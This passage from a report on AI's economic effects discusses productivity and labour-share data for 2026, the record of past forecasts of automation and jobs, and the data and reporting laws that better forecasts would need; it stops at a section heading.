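Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. When a saving is large, the result also depends on how people respond to the lower price. The table compares the theorem's formula with two simple cases for tasks that make up 20% of the economy. In the first, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels however cheap wheels become. In the second, customers buy enough extra of the cheaper work to keep its share of spending at 20%.

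| Cost saving on 20% of the economy | Hulten's formula | Fixed proportions | Constant share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| 90% | 18% | 22% | 58% |
| 99% | 20% | 25% | 151% |

The choice makes little difference for savings like those in the early trials, but a large one if agents make work almost free. In that case, the dispute is about how easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones.

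*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the calculation covers the less important ways AI could raise output, and that its most serious omission is faster research. The essay suggests that productivity growth could double if more fields come to rely on computing power for their discoveries. If total factor productivity would otherwise grow by 1% a year, doubling that rate for ten years would leave it about 10% higher than without AI, even if AI saved no time elsewhere. That is about 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

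The formula also leaves out products that nobody could buy before, since they have no earlier cost to save. It takes the amount of adoption as given, although firms will hand over more tasks as agents get cheaper and better. A ten-year estimate based on 2023 prices and error rates will miss this increase in adoption.

Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reports that Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, thinks AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average. There is some early evidence of faster research inside AI companies, where METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But improving software is unusually easy to speed up because an AI can run the experiments on a computer, while a drug company would still have to wait for its patients to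 recover.

The usual objection to the high estimates is that tasks AI can't do hold back growth, in research and elsewhere, as in the O-ring and weak-link models of automation. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) connects this to an effect that William Baumol described in the 1960s. Work such as care and oversight stays economically important, however cheap the automated work becomes. In the fixed-proportions column of the table, making a fifth of the economy's work free raises output by 25%, and further improvement in that work adds nothing.

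The reply is strong against forecasts that infer explosive growth from nearly free software. It is weaker against a forecast of 5% or 10%, which is possible in the table even with fixed proportions. The limit can also rise, because agents can learn some of the tasks that hold back the rest.

### Who gets the gain

If pay rose at the same rate as productivity, someone earning $60,000 a year would earn about $400 more per year after ten years by Acemoglu's estimate, and nearly $12,000 more by the published *Scaling Laws* figure. Pay may not rise at that rate, though, because automation can also change labour's share, the part of the economy's income that goes to workers as pay and benefits.

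*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses a model in which the economy spends the same amount on every task, and capital (machines and software) does some tasks while people do the rest. Labour's share of income is then the share of tasks that people do. If people do 60 of every 100 tasks and AI takes over ten of them, labour's share falls from 60% to 50%, whether the AI is slightly cheaper than a person or nearly free. The price of AI does affect output. Total pay holds steady if output rises by 20% (0.60 / 0.50), and grows if output rises more. Wages rise in the cases the paper studies, so labour's share can fall while pay goes up.

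### Output per hour in 2026

US productivity growth is slightly above its long-run average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of 2.1% for the annual rise in output per hour in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised it to 2.4% in December. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

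How much AI could have contributed to growth depends on what growth would have been without it. If growth would have matched its average since 1947, 0.2 percentage points are left to explain. If it would have stayed at its 2007–2019 rate, 0.9 points are left. Neither baseline is obviously right, and the difference between them is far larger than the effect Acemoglu predicts. The December revision alone was 0.3 points, more than four times his predicted annual gain. If he is right, AI's effect will be too small to see in these figures. A gain of 20% over ten years would add about 1.8 points a year and would eventually be easy to see.

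The timing also weakens the case that AI is the cause, because the period since 2019 includes nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) quotes Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, as saying that the productivity gains behind rising profits largely predate the AI boom.

Output per hour can also rise because of spending on AI, before anyone uses it to work faster. A new data centre counts as output while companies build it. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, mainly because investment accelerated. Imported chips don't add to GDP, since statisticians subtract imports, but American-made equipment and construction work do.

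The boom can change average output per worker just by moving people between kinds of work. In an invented economy, 90 office workers each produce $100,000 a year and ten people who make power equipment each produce $300,000, for an average of $120,000. If two office workers move to the equipment factory, the average rises by 3.3%, although nobody does their job any faster. More building work could lower the average if builders produce less per hour than office staff, so the boom's net effect on productivity isn't obvious.

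### Labour's share in 2026

Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, labour's share of nonfarm business output, was 52.7%, the lowest since 1947. The two measures differ partly because the Bureau's also estimates pay for the self-employed.

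Labour's share of income falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.4%, while real hourly compensation, which includes benefits, rose by 0.7%. If both were adjusted for inflation with the same price index, that gap would lower labour's share by about 0.9 percentage points. Most of the gain in output per hour did not go to workers, and unit profits at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%.

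The decline in labour's share of US national income began long before AI agents, so it cannot be explained entirely by agents taking over tasks and their owners collecting the income, as in the task model. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. AI may have added to the recent fall, but estimating how much requires an assumption about how far the older causes alone would have lowered the share by now.

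Data centres also lower labour's share, even if the AI inside them hasn't replaced anyone, because they need few staff once they open and most of their income goes to their owners. The share is measured against gross domestic income, which includes depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out. AI chips lose their value quickly, so part of the income that doesn't go to workers only pays to replace chips. Rugaber notes that many Federal Reserve officials blame the data-centre building boom for faster price rises, so it may be reducing real pay as well.

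### The lag

Even a very useful technology can take years to raise measured productivity, because firms have to reorganise before they benefit. The economic historian Paul David described this delay in the case of electricity. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains came in the 1920s, once owners had redesigned their buildings around the motors.

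Measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 staff takes five of them off their normal work for a year to rebuild its processes around agents. Measured output per employee falls by 5%, because official statistics don't count most of the reorganisation as output. If agents then let the firm make 10% more than it originally did, measured output per employee rises by 16% the following year (110 / 95). The statistics therefore understate the firm's productivity growth in the first year and overstate it in the second.

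Most firms still seem to be early in this process, since few employees say that AI has transformed how their organisation works. Weak productivity figures would therefore be poor evidence that agents don't save time. But people could use this lag to explain away almost any weak figure, and it doesn't explain the strong ones. If firms are still paying for reorganisation, AI should be lowering measured productivity, which makes it harder to attribute the 2.4% to AI.

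Warsh warned that if expected returns on AI investment fall after so much spending, share prices could drop and unemployment could rise. People would then lose their jobs because AI had done less than investors hoped, but the national figures for that quarter would look much the same as if AI had replaced them.

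## Forecasts of workforce effects and their record

Students choosing a degree and governments planning for unemployment need to know about the job market in 2030 or 2035, so they have to rely on forecasts. A forecast is a statement about the future that a later observation could show to be wrong. "US employment will be 3.5% higher in 2035 than in 2025" is a forecast, because anyone can check it in 2035.

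Many of the figures quoted in the debate about AI and jobs are not testable forecasts. A scenario describes what would follow if something else happened first, so it can be tested only if that condition comes true. A warning that jobs could disappear is compatible with none disappearing. An exposure count estimates how much work AI could speed up, so no employment figure can contradict it. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics released its own exposure ratings in August 2026, it explained in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that they do not forecast employment, wages, adoption or the replacement of workers. The ratings rank occupations against one another, so some would rank highest even if AI could do very little.

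A forecast can also be a probability, which a single outcome rarely refutes, so researchers score many such forecasts together. They often square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and average the results, with lower averages being better. For example, a forecast that gives an event a 14% chance scores 0.02 if the event doesn't happen and 0.74 if it does.

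### How forecasters get their numbers

To make its official employment projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how fast each industry will grow and extends past changes in the industry's mix of occupations. It then adjusts for new technology, usually only when there is convincing evidence of a lasting change. According to the Bureau's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, it also assumes stable economic growth and full employment in the final year. The projections can therefore show clerks' share of employment falling as nurses' share rises, but they can't show AI causing mass unemployment because they assume full employment.

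The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) shows total employment growing from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, about a third of the previous decade's growth rate. Office and administrative support loses 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%, while computer and mathematical occupations grow by 7.3%. Some individual occupations shrink much faster. TechInformed reports that the Bureau expects employment of word processors and typists to fall by 34%. The Bureau gives no range for these figures and advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes instead of the exact values.

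In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios, in which AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid, and made forecasts under each. In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

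They gave a 39% chance to the slow scenario, in which AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. The survey closed in February 2026, and METR has since estimated that GPT-6 Astra completes half of software tasks that take a person a working week. METR's tasks are better defined than most freelance jobs, but the slow scenario already looks unlikely for software.

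Much of the survey is about labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that economists' median forecast for 2050 is 59.2% after slow AI progress, 57.0% after moderate progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. The slow and rapid forecasts differ by 4.2 points, but the economists' 80% range within the rapid scenario alone runs from 45.5% to 61%, nearly four times as wide. Even if economists knew how good AI would be in 2030, they would still disagree widely about its effects on jobs. Karger and colleagues reach the same conclusion by statistically breaking down the variation in the answers.

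Forecasters also disagree about how participation would change without AI. In the rapid scenario, economists attribute about half of the fall in participation to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. They attribute the other half, nearly 4 points, to causes such as an ageing population. But the Congressional Budget Office expects participation of 62.2% in 2050, hardly lower than today, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey.

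Scenario models specify how quickly employers will adopt AI. Suppose agents can do 40% of an occupation's work, and a firm that uses them saves half of that time after checking their output, or 20% of its labour in that occupation. If 25% of firms adopt agents by 2028 and 60% by 2032, the occupation needs 5% less labour in 2028 and 12% less in 2032, not counting any extra demand for its work. A survey in 2028 could show that the adoption path was wrong, which is four years before the 2032 jobs forecast can be checked.

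Published models often do not estimate the number of jobs affected. Gupta and Kumar's model, for example, assumes adoption rates for each city and year but produces a risk score rather than an employment forecast. Karger and colleagues cite a projection by Arnon, made with the Wharton Budget Model, that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. These figures do not give the effect on employment either.

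Forecasters who extrapolate capability assume that the recent pace will last. For example, if the trend in METR's time horizons continues, sometime between mid-2027 and early 2028 agents would be able to complete month-long software tasks with 50% success. Inferring job losses from that date also requires every later premise of the argument for falling employment.

Crowd forecasts combine the estimates of many people, who may use any of these methods. Forecasters on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, expect US employment to be up 1% by 2027, down 0.5% by 2030 and down 4% by 2035. They also expect median wages to grow and the average working week to be about two hours shorter by 2035. If the week is 38 hours now, total hours worked would fall by about 9%, more than twice the percentage fall in employment.

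| Forecast | What it measures | Date | Central figure | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US employment | 2035 | +3.5% from 2025 | No range |
| Metaculus | US employment | 2035 | −4% | Forecasters revise it continuously |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | Labour force participation | 2030 | 59.1% | 54.7–62.3% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists, rapid progress | Labour force participation | 2050 | 55.0% | 45.5–61.0% |

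The official and crowd forecasts for 2035 differ by 7.5 percentage points, or nearly 13 million jobs, though they may not count exactly the same workers. They can't both be close to the truth, so employment data for 2035 will be a useful test of them. The forecasts for the rapid scenario will probably never be tested, because economists think that scenario has only a 14% chance of happening.

### What AI company leaders have predicted

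Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known prediction in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The word "could" makes this a warning, but if it is read as a forecast, its five-year window ends in May 2030.

The earliest date in his range has passed, and unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rate of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed people, up from about 7 million. To get there by May 2030, the number would have to rise by around 240,000 a month. Even in the rapid scenario, economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast unemployment of 6%.

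The prediction about entry-level jobs also looks far off to date. In the payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations fell by 11% between late 2022 and June 2026. Whole occupations rarely halve in five years. One Metaculus forecaster cites the example of photographic process workers, whose numbers halved between 2010 and 2015 after new technology made most of their work obsolete. A Bureau of Labor Statistics article found that only 21 of 669 occupations, with 1% of jobs in 1999, lost half or more of their jobs per decade over the following two decades.

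Entry-level jobs can disappear faster than whole occupations because beginners soon move up and firms can stop replacing them. But for Amodei's figure to prove right, firms across the economy would still have to cut recruitment far more than they have so far.

Other leaders have made vaguer predictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear, without saying which ones or when. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said AI "will eliminate jobs", which is almost certainly true, but total employment could still rise. Leaders of AI companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models, so their forecasts of what AI will be able to do deserve attention. But they have no special knowledge of how many more audits or insurance policies people will buy when prices fall, and their companies gain if investors expect AI to replace labour.

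### Offshoring and the jobs that stayed

In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that between 22% and 29% of US jobs were at high risk of moving abroad. He rated occupations by whether the work had to be done in a particular place and whether its quality would suffer if it were done remotely. He rated programmers and data-entry workers as high risk and janitors and childcare workers as safe.

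Ozimek's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019) compared the scores with job growth in 414 occupations over the following decade and found no relationship. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a newspaper report on the results for 26 of the most offshorable occupations. Fifteen had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, and the 26 occupations together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs.

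Blinder was right that people could do this work from a distance. The share of US workers based at home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and the increase was largest in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. The premise about adoption was wrong, because employers used the technology to hire people elsewhere in the US far more than abroad. Ozimek suggests that American clients value a shared language and culture and that American workers' high productivity makes up for their cost.

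The absence of a relationship does not show that offshoring had no effect. Many of the offshorable occupations were skilled office jobs, which might have grown faster than other occupations if no work had gone abroad.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702 occupations using O\*NET's descriptions of the work. They estimated which jobs could technically be automated, perhaps within a decade or two, and did not try to estimate how many would disappear. The figure is therefore closer to a count of exposed jobs than a forecast, though many people read it as one.

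The Bureau of Labor Statistics tested that reading on 27 occupations that well-known works on automation had used as examples. Between 2008 and 2018, total employment in these occupations grew 7.5%, compared with 6.6% for all jobs. A fall of 47% in 20 years would mean losing about a quarter of all jobs each decade. Only 9% of jobs in 1999 were in occupations that shrank that fast over the next two decades.

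One reason the forecasts failed is that they overestimated what machines could do. ITIF (2022), a technology think tank, pointed out that an AI program could generate pictures but couldn't create a robot that lays carpet. It also noted that US productivity growth had been weak since 2013, whereas output per worker would have risen enormously if machines had taken over half of all jobs. Forecasts also missed changes in demand. The Bureau had expected the number of people who move freight and stock by hand to fall slightly between 2008 and 2018, but it rose by 27.5%, probably helped by online shopping.

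ITIF published its assessment two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Bureau's 20-year horizon still has a few years left. The 47% estimate could therefore turn out less wrong than it looked in 2022, at least for office work.

### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years have now passed, and the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the US supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over the next 30 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts radiologists' average salary at $571,000 in 2025,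 which is hard to reconcile with falling demand.

The Mayo Clinic is a single employer that may have grown for its own reasons, but the national forecast and the pay are consistent with its growth. Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about what AI would do from his advice to stop training people. The prediction has held up fairly well. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, although reaching that level took longer than five years.

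The advice failed because it assumed that reading scans was the whole job and that the need for radiologists was fixed. The Decoder reports that Hinton now thinks the general direction was right but that AI makes radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". Greater efficiency could still mean fewer radiologists if hospitals ordered the same number of scans, so premise 5, about extra demand, was the one that was wrong. If medical schools had taken the advice, hospitals would now be short of specialists who take many years to train.

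### Official projections and straight lines

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has been making occupational forecasts since the 1940s. Maxim Massenkoff, now at Anthropic, checked those published up to the 1990s. NPR's *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026) reports that the third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57% over two decades, while the third with the worst outlook grew by 12%. The forecasts were informative, but Massenkoff found that extending existing trends would have worked almost as well. Anthropic's economists conclude that the official outlook has added little to a straight-line trend.

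The Bureau's review of its projections for 2014 to 2024 found similar results. The Bureau correctly predicted whether employment would grow or shrink in 86% of occupational groups. Because 18 of the 22 major groups grew, predicting growth for every group would have been right for about 82% of them. The Bureau also compared its projections with a simple model in which every occupation keeps its share of total employment. Its errors for detailed occupations added up to 19.6 percentage points of employment, compared with 21.1 for the simple model.

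Total employment is harder to predict. The Bureau projected growth of 6.5% between 2014 and 2024, but employment grew by 12.9%. For 2008 to 2018, it projected 10.1% and employment grew by 6.6%. The projections assumed steady growth and full employment, but a deep recession and the long recovery that followed changed the totals more than any technology did. The Bureau projects growth of only 3.5% for the next decade, so errors of this size could hide a large effect of AI in either direction.

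Some of the Bureau's largest misses were for occupations that technology shrank. It projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 3% between 2008 and 2018, but the number fell by 41%. It projected an 11% fall for telemarketers, but the actual fall was 51%. Changes to the official job categories may explain part of these differences, but the Bureau's preference for projecting gradual change probably contributed too.

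### Whether the past is a good guide to agents

People remember failed predictions of mass unemployment better than failed reassurances, so the famous cases are a biased sample. In the 1940s, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook predicted that the decline of telegraph operators would be too gradual to cause heavy, prolonged layoffs. Recent forecasts of AI capabilities and adoption have also been too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of tasks AI would be able to complete, and within two months she found her forecast much too conservative. US businesses have also adopted AI slightly faster than they predicted.

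Even very useful technologies have changed the mix of jobs slowly, which is the case for trusting the record. According to Brookings, a think tank, the mix of US occupations has changed over the past three years at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. In both periods, employers took years to reorganise while people found other work. Forecasters who looked only at what a machine could do underestimated how much work would remain and how many new customers would appear.

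The case against relying on these precedents is that people kept the work that earlier technology couldn't do. Image-reading software can't discuss a patient with a surgeon, so hospitals still needed radiologists. A general agent could also do much of the remaining office work, including new tasks that would otherwise have employed the people it displaced. Offshoring is an especially doubtful precedent. If American clients preferred American workers because of a shared language and culture, agents that write fluent English and know how American businesses work don't face the same obstacle. They also cost far less than a person in any country.

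Levanon, an economist at the Burning Glass Institute, reports some evidence that employment trends have broken with the past. Several occupations that were adding workers only a few years ago are now losing them, and the decline of particular industries can't explain the losses because these occupations are shrinking within industries. Over the same period, annual growth rose from 1.6% to 2.9% for engineers and from 2.0% to 4.1% for life scientists. Levanon thinks the difference depends on how completely an employer can turn a job into a process that someone can specify and check. The end of the pandemic hiring boom could have caused some of these reversals, but extending the earlier trends would have produced forecasts of growth for the occupations that are now shrinking.

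The two positions differ less on the next few years than on what follows. Firms that use agents still have to reorganise and settle who is liable for mistakes, so past adoption is a reasonable guide to how fast employers will change. It is a much weaker guide to how much work will be left for people afterwards. One Metaculus forecaster expects unfinished tasks, new jobs and extra demand to limit job losses until 2030, as they did in the past, but expects AI to have improved enough by 2035 to outweigh all three.

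## The evidence a forecast needs

The official and crowd forecasts of US employment in 2035 differ by nearly 13 million jobs, partly because forecasters have to guess several quantities that better data could narrow. For a single occupation, most of them fit into one formula:

labour saved = share of work time × (success rate − review cost) × adoption

The share of work time is the share spent on tasks that an agent could attempt. The review cost is the time spent checking the agent's work, as a fraction of the time the whole task takes by hand. The term in brackets is the saving from trying the agent first and redoing the failures, as in the GDPval calculation.

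In a hypothetical occupation, agents can attempt tasks that fill 40% of the week, 70% of attempts succeed, checking each attempt takes 27% of the time the task originally took, and half of employers adopt agents. The occupation then needs 8.6% less labour for the same output. If the true figures could be 30–50% for work time, 60–80% for success, 20–35% for checking and 30–70% for adoption, the labour saved could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%. If adoption were known to be exactly 50%, the range would still be about 4–15%.

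The formula also leaves out demand and new tasks. If agents save 21% of the labour at no cost and firms pass on the whole saving, employment falls by 11% when the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by 13% when it is 1.5. A forecaster with perfect data on everything except this elasticity would still not know whether employment will rise or fall.

| Quantity | Best current source | Main gap | Feasible improvement |
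|---|---|---|---|
| Success on whole work units | Remote Labor Index, Epoch's tests on its own tasks | Nobody drew the tasks at random from paid work | Employers test agents on a random sample of finished jobs |
| Review cost | GDPval's estimates of review time | Leaves out mistakes that reviewers miss | Employers log review time and errors found later |
| Share of work time | O\*NET ratings of task frequency | Broad tasks and no record of hours | A time diary in a household survey |
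| Adoption by firms | Census Bureau business survey | Shows whether a firm uses AI but not for how much work | AI companies publish usage by industry and firm size |
| Demand response | Industry statistics on prices and sales | Prices and sales change for many other reasons | Firms vary their fees at random and record sales |
| New tasks | Job advertisements | Miss new duties that existing staff take on | A yearly survey question about added tasks |

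Demand response has the weakest source, and even the improvement in the table can overstate it by counting customers who switch from competitors. Suppose a bookkeeping firm offers a random half of its potential customers a 20% lower fee and signs up 30% more of them than of the other half. That suggests an elasticity of 1.5. But if two-thirds of the extra customers would otherwise have hired another bookkeeper, the elasticity for bookkeeping as a whole is closer to 0.5. The firm needs to ask new customers how they handled their bookkeeping before.

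### Three gaps in the data

Official surveys are too small to follow young workers in a single occupation. If a monthly survey reaches one worker in 2,500, and 100,000 people aged 22 to 25 work as software developers, the survey would include about 40 of them. Chance alone could easily move that number by 12 in either direction, which is more than the eight or so that a 19% fall would remove. Chandar (2025) says in *AI and Labor Markets* that weak evidence from household surveys left him very uncertain about young workers until he and his co-authors analysed the payroll records.

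Those payroll records are private, as are most records of AI use. Outsiders therefore can't check how researchers cleaned the records, even when the results depend on it, as the within-firm estimates did. Chandar is one of the few economists with access to the payroll data, and he signed a letter to the Department of Labor because he thinks everyone should be able to examine data of this quality.

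A fairly cheap change could help with both problems. In July 2026 Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center think tank, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that employers add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already report. She also proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and pay, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with those that don't, without depending on one payroll company's clients.

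Occupation lists also change more slowly than the work. SCSP's *AI and the Future of Work*, the preliminary findings of a task force run by a non-profit and the chip maker Nvidia, gives the example of a financial analyst who used to build models and now tests ones that AI has built, with no change in title or headcount. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, whose labour goes into every language model. O\*NET also describes American jobs, so to use the 2023 exposure scores, the Danish researchers had to restrict their study to occupations with a clear match in the international classification.

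### Why Brookings finds the evidence inconclusive

Brookings reviewed the research when fewer than a fifth of US firms used AI. It concluded that claims of harm to particular groups of workers were premature, partly because studies of labour demand disagree. The payroll study found a shortfall among exposed young workers, while Eckhardt and Goldschlag, using a household survey, found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. Exposed occupations may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how much tariffs affect them and how much they rely on immigrant workers.

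The review also argues that even a solid finding about current AI is weak evidence about the future, because AI is changing so quickly that a good study of one generation of models may soon be out of date.

The review's remaining reason is that researchers have concentrated on how many workers employers want. AI could also change how many people want to work, for example by taking over household chores, or how easily applicants and employers find each other. The review compares this to the contraceptive pill, which transformed women's careers, although few economists would list it among the technologies that changed the labour market. Brookings warns of "streetlamp bias", the tendency to study whatever the available data cover. The greater attention given to exposure scores than to the elasticity of demand looks like an example.

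The verdict still holds for the cause and size of any effect. It is slightly out of date as a description of the evidence, because the gap among young workers has widened and a quarter of businesses now use AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

### Public trackers and repeatable tests

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched AI Economic Indicators, a free website with three dashboards, on 10 June. One updates the payroll comparison of young and older workers every month, one tracks AI adoption by workers and firms, and one tracks productivity and investment for signs that AI is speeding up growth. Monthly updates can show a change in hiring long before a journal article would. They don't solve the access problem, because the public sees the results but the lab keeps the individual records. Monthly figures also make it easy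 to read too much into small changes.

Exposure scores need regular updating too. Mouchel and colleagues used downloadable AI models and stored every output so that anyone can rerun their scoring. They also designed a scheduled process for comparing two versions task by task. If a later version uses newer models as raters, a higher score could mean that AI has improved or that the new raters give higher scores for the same capabilities. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by running the old raters alongside the new ones, which is possible only because the old models remain available.

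Their index also shows the limits of one AI company's records. Only 7.6% of the tasks they matched had any recorded use in Anthropic's measure, and a zero could mean either that AI doesn't help with the task or that workers use another product. Chandar suggests that AI companies survey users about their occupations, which would be more reliable than inferring them from conversations. The evidence in the table's adoption row won't improve much until several companies publish comparable figures.

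Employers can measure how often agents succeed at their own work and how long people spend checking the output. Epoch has come closest to doing this, with rounds of tests in October and November. These tests would be more useful for forecasting if each organisation kept scoring tasks that agents had already mastered, weighted every task by the staff time it takes, and recorded checking time. A hundred organisations doing this each year would provide much better evidence than another general benchmark, even if those that volunteered were keener on AI than most employers.

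### Laws that require employers to report

New York was the first state to ask employers about AI when they announce mass layoffs. Since March 2025, its form has asked whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer who ticks the box must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none cited AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, also reported no such notices in December.

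In public announcements, by contrast, employers attributed 142,393 US job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Giella cites. The figures cover different places, but a national share of 21% is hard to reconcile with zero in New York. Employers have reasons to mention AI to investors and to leave it off a government form, so neither number is a good estimate of the jobs that AI replaced.

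Other states are following New York:

- Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026 and requires employers to say in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.
- California's governor signed SB 951 on 30 September. It adds AI to the state's existing layoff notices without changing which employers they cover, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, an analysis by a law firm. It takes effect in 2027, and the state will publish quarterly summaries.
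- New York's legislature passed a broader bill in June, the AI Labor Information Act. Businesses with more than 50 employees would report every year on how AI affects their hiring and practices, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Lawmakers were still urging the governor to sign it in early September, as *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports.

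A bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and House members introduced their own version in June 2026. It had not become law by early December. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which had a Senate hearing in July, would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data on their use of it.

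GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from an AI policy research group, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. If a firm loses a client, buys agents and cuts ten jobs in the same quarter, its managers can't easily tell the causes apart. Layoff notices also miss reduced hiring, the most likely early effect. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of California's bill would have made employers report when they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI, but Littler's summary of the final law mentions only mass layoffs, relocations and terminations. New York's annual reports would probably be more useful than either kind of notice, especially if they included facts such as the number of vacancies left unfilled.

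### Designs that could show cause

A firm that introduces agents gradually can learn a lot about their effects by choosing at random which offices get them first. Suppose an insurer equips ten of its 40 offices each quarter and compares hiring there with hiring in the offices still waiting. If the insurer moves staff from equipped offices to waiting ones, the comparison will show a large effect even though nobody has lost a job. The comparison also ends after a year, when every office has agents, and it doesn't measure effects on rival insurers.

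Chandar proposes an experiment in which an AI company offers discounts to randomly selected firms, and researchers track employment at firms with and without the discount for months or years. Suppose 40% of the firms with the discount adopt AI, compared with 30% of the others, and employment grows by 0.5 percentage points less in the discount group. The discount leads one in ten firms to adopt AI, so adoption reduces employment growth at those firms by an estimated 5 percentage points (0.5 / 0.10).

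Such an experiment would have to be very large. If yearly employment growth varied between firms with a standard deviation of 30 points, researchers would need about 56,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.5-point gap. A bigger discount would help by changing more decisions. The result would apply to firms whose decisions depend on the price, and it would not separate lost jobs from jobs that moved to or from competitors. The company could account for those moves by offering the discount to nearly all accounting firms in some cities and none in others, but this would still miss effects on firms that sell nationwide.

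Researchers could study how hiring changes when firms adopt AI, without running an experiment, by linking usage records to payroll records. A trusted third party could match an AI company's data on each employer with monthly headcounts by age and occupation, so that researchers could see whether junior hiring changes after a firm starts giving analysts' tasks to AI. Linking records the same way in Denmark and the US would also help explain why studies of adopting firms there disagree, because differences in measures and methods would no longer be a possible cause. But employers would still have chosen whether to adopt AI, and the records would omit freelancers and staff who use personal accounts.

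To register a forecast in advance, researchers publish a prediction and a scoring rule before the figures exist. This can't establish cause alone, but it stops people from fitting an explanation to the data afterwards. If high interest rates caused the shortfall among young workers, it should shrink some time after rates fall. If disrupted schooling caused it, it should shrink as people who finished school after the pandemic reach 22. If AI caused it, it should keep growing, and fastest in the occupations where agents improve most. Stanford's monthly updates would make these predictions easy to check, although the answer could take years and more than one explanation could be partly right. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, includes a forecasting prize that could pay for this work.

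### Preparing for several outcomes

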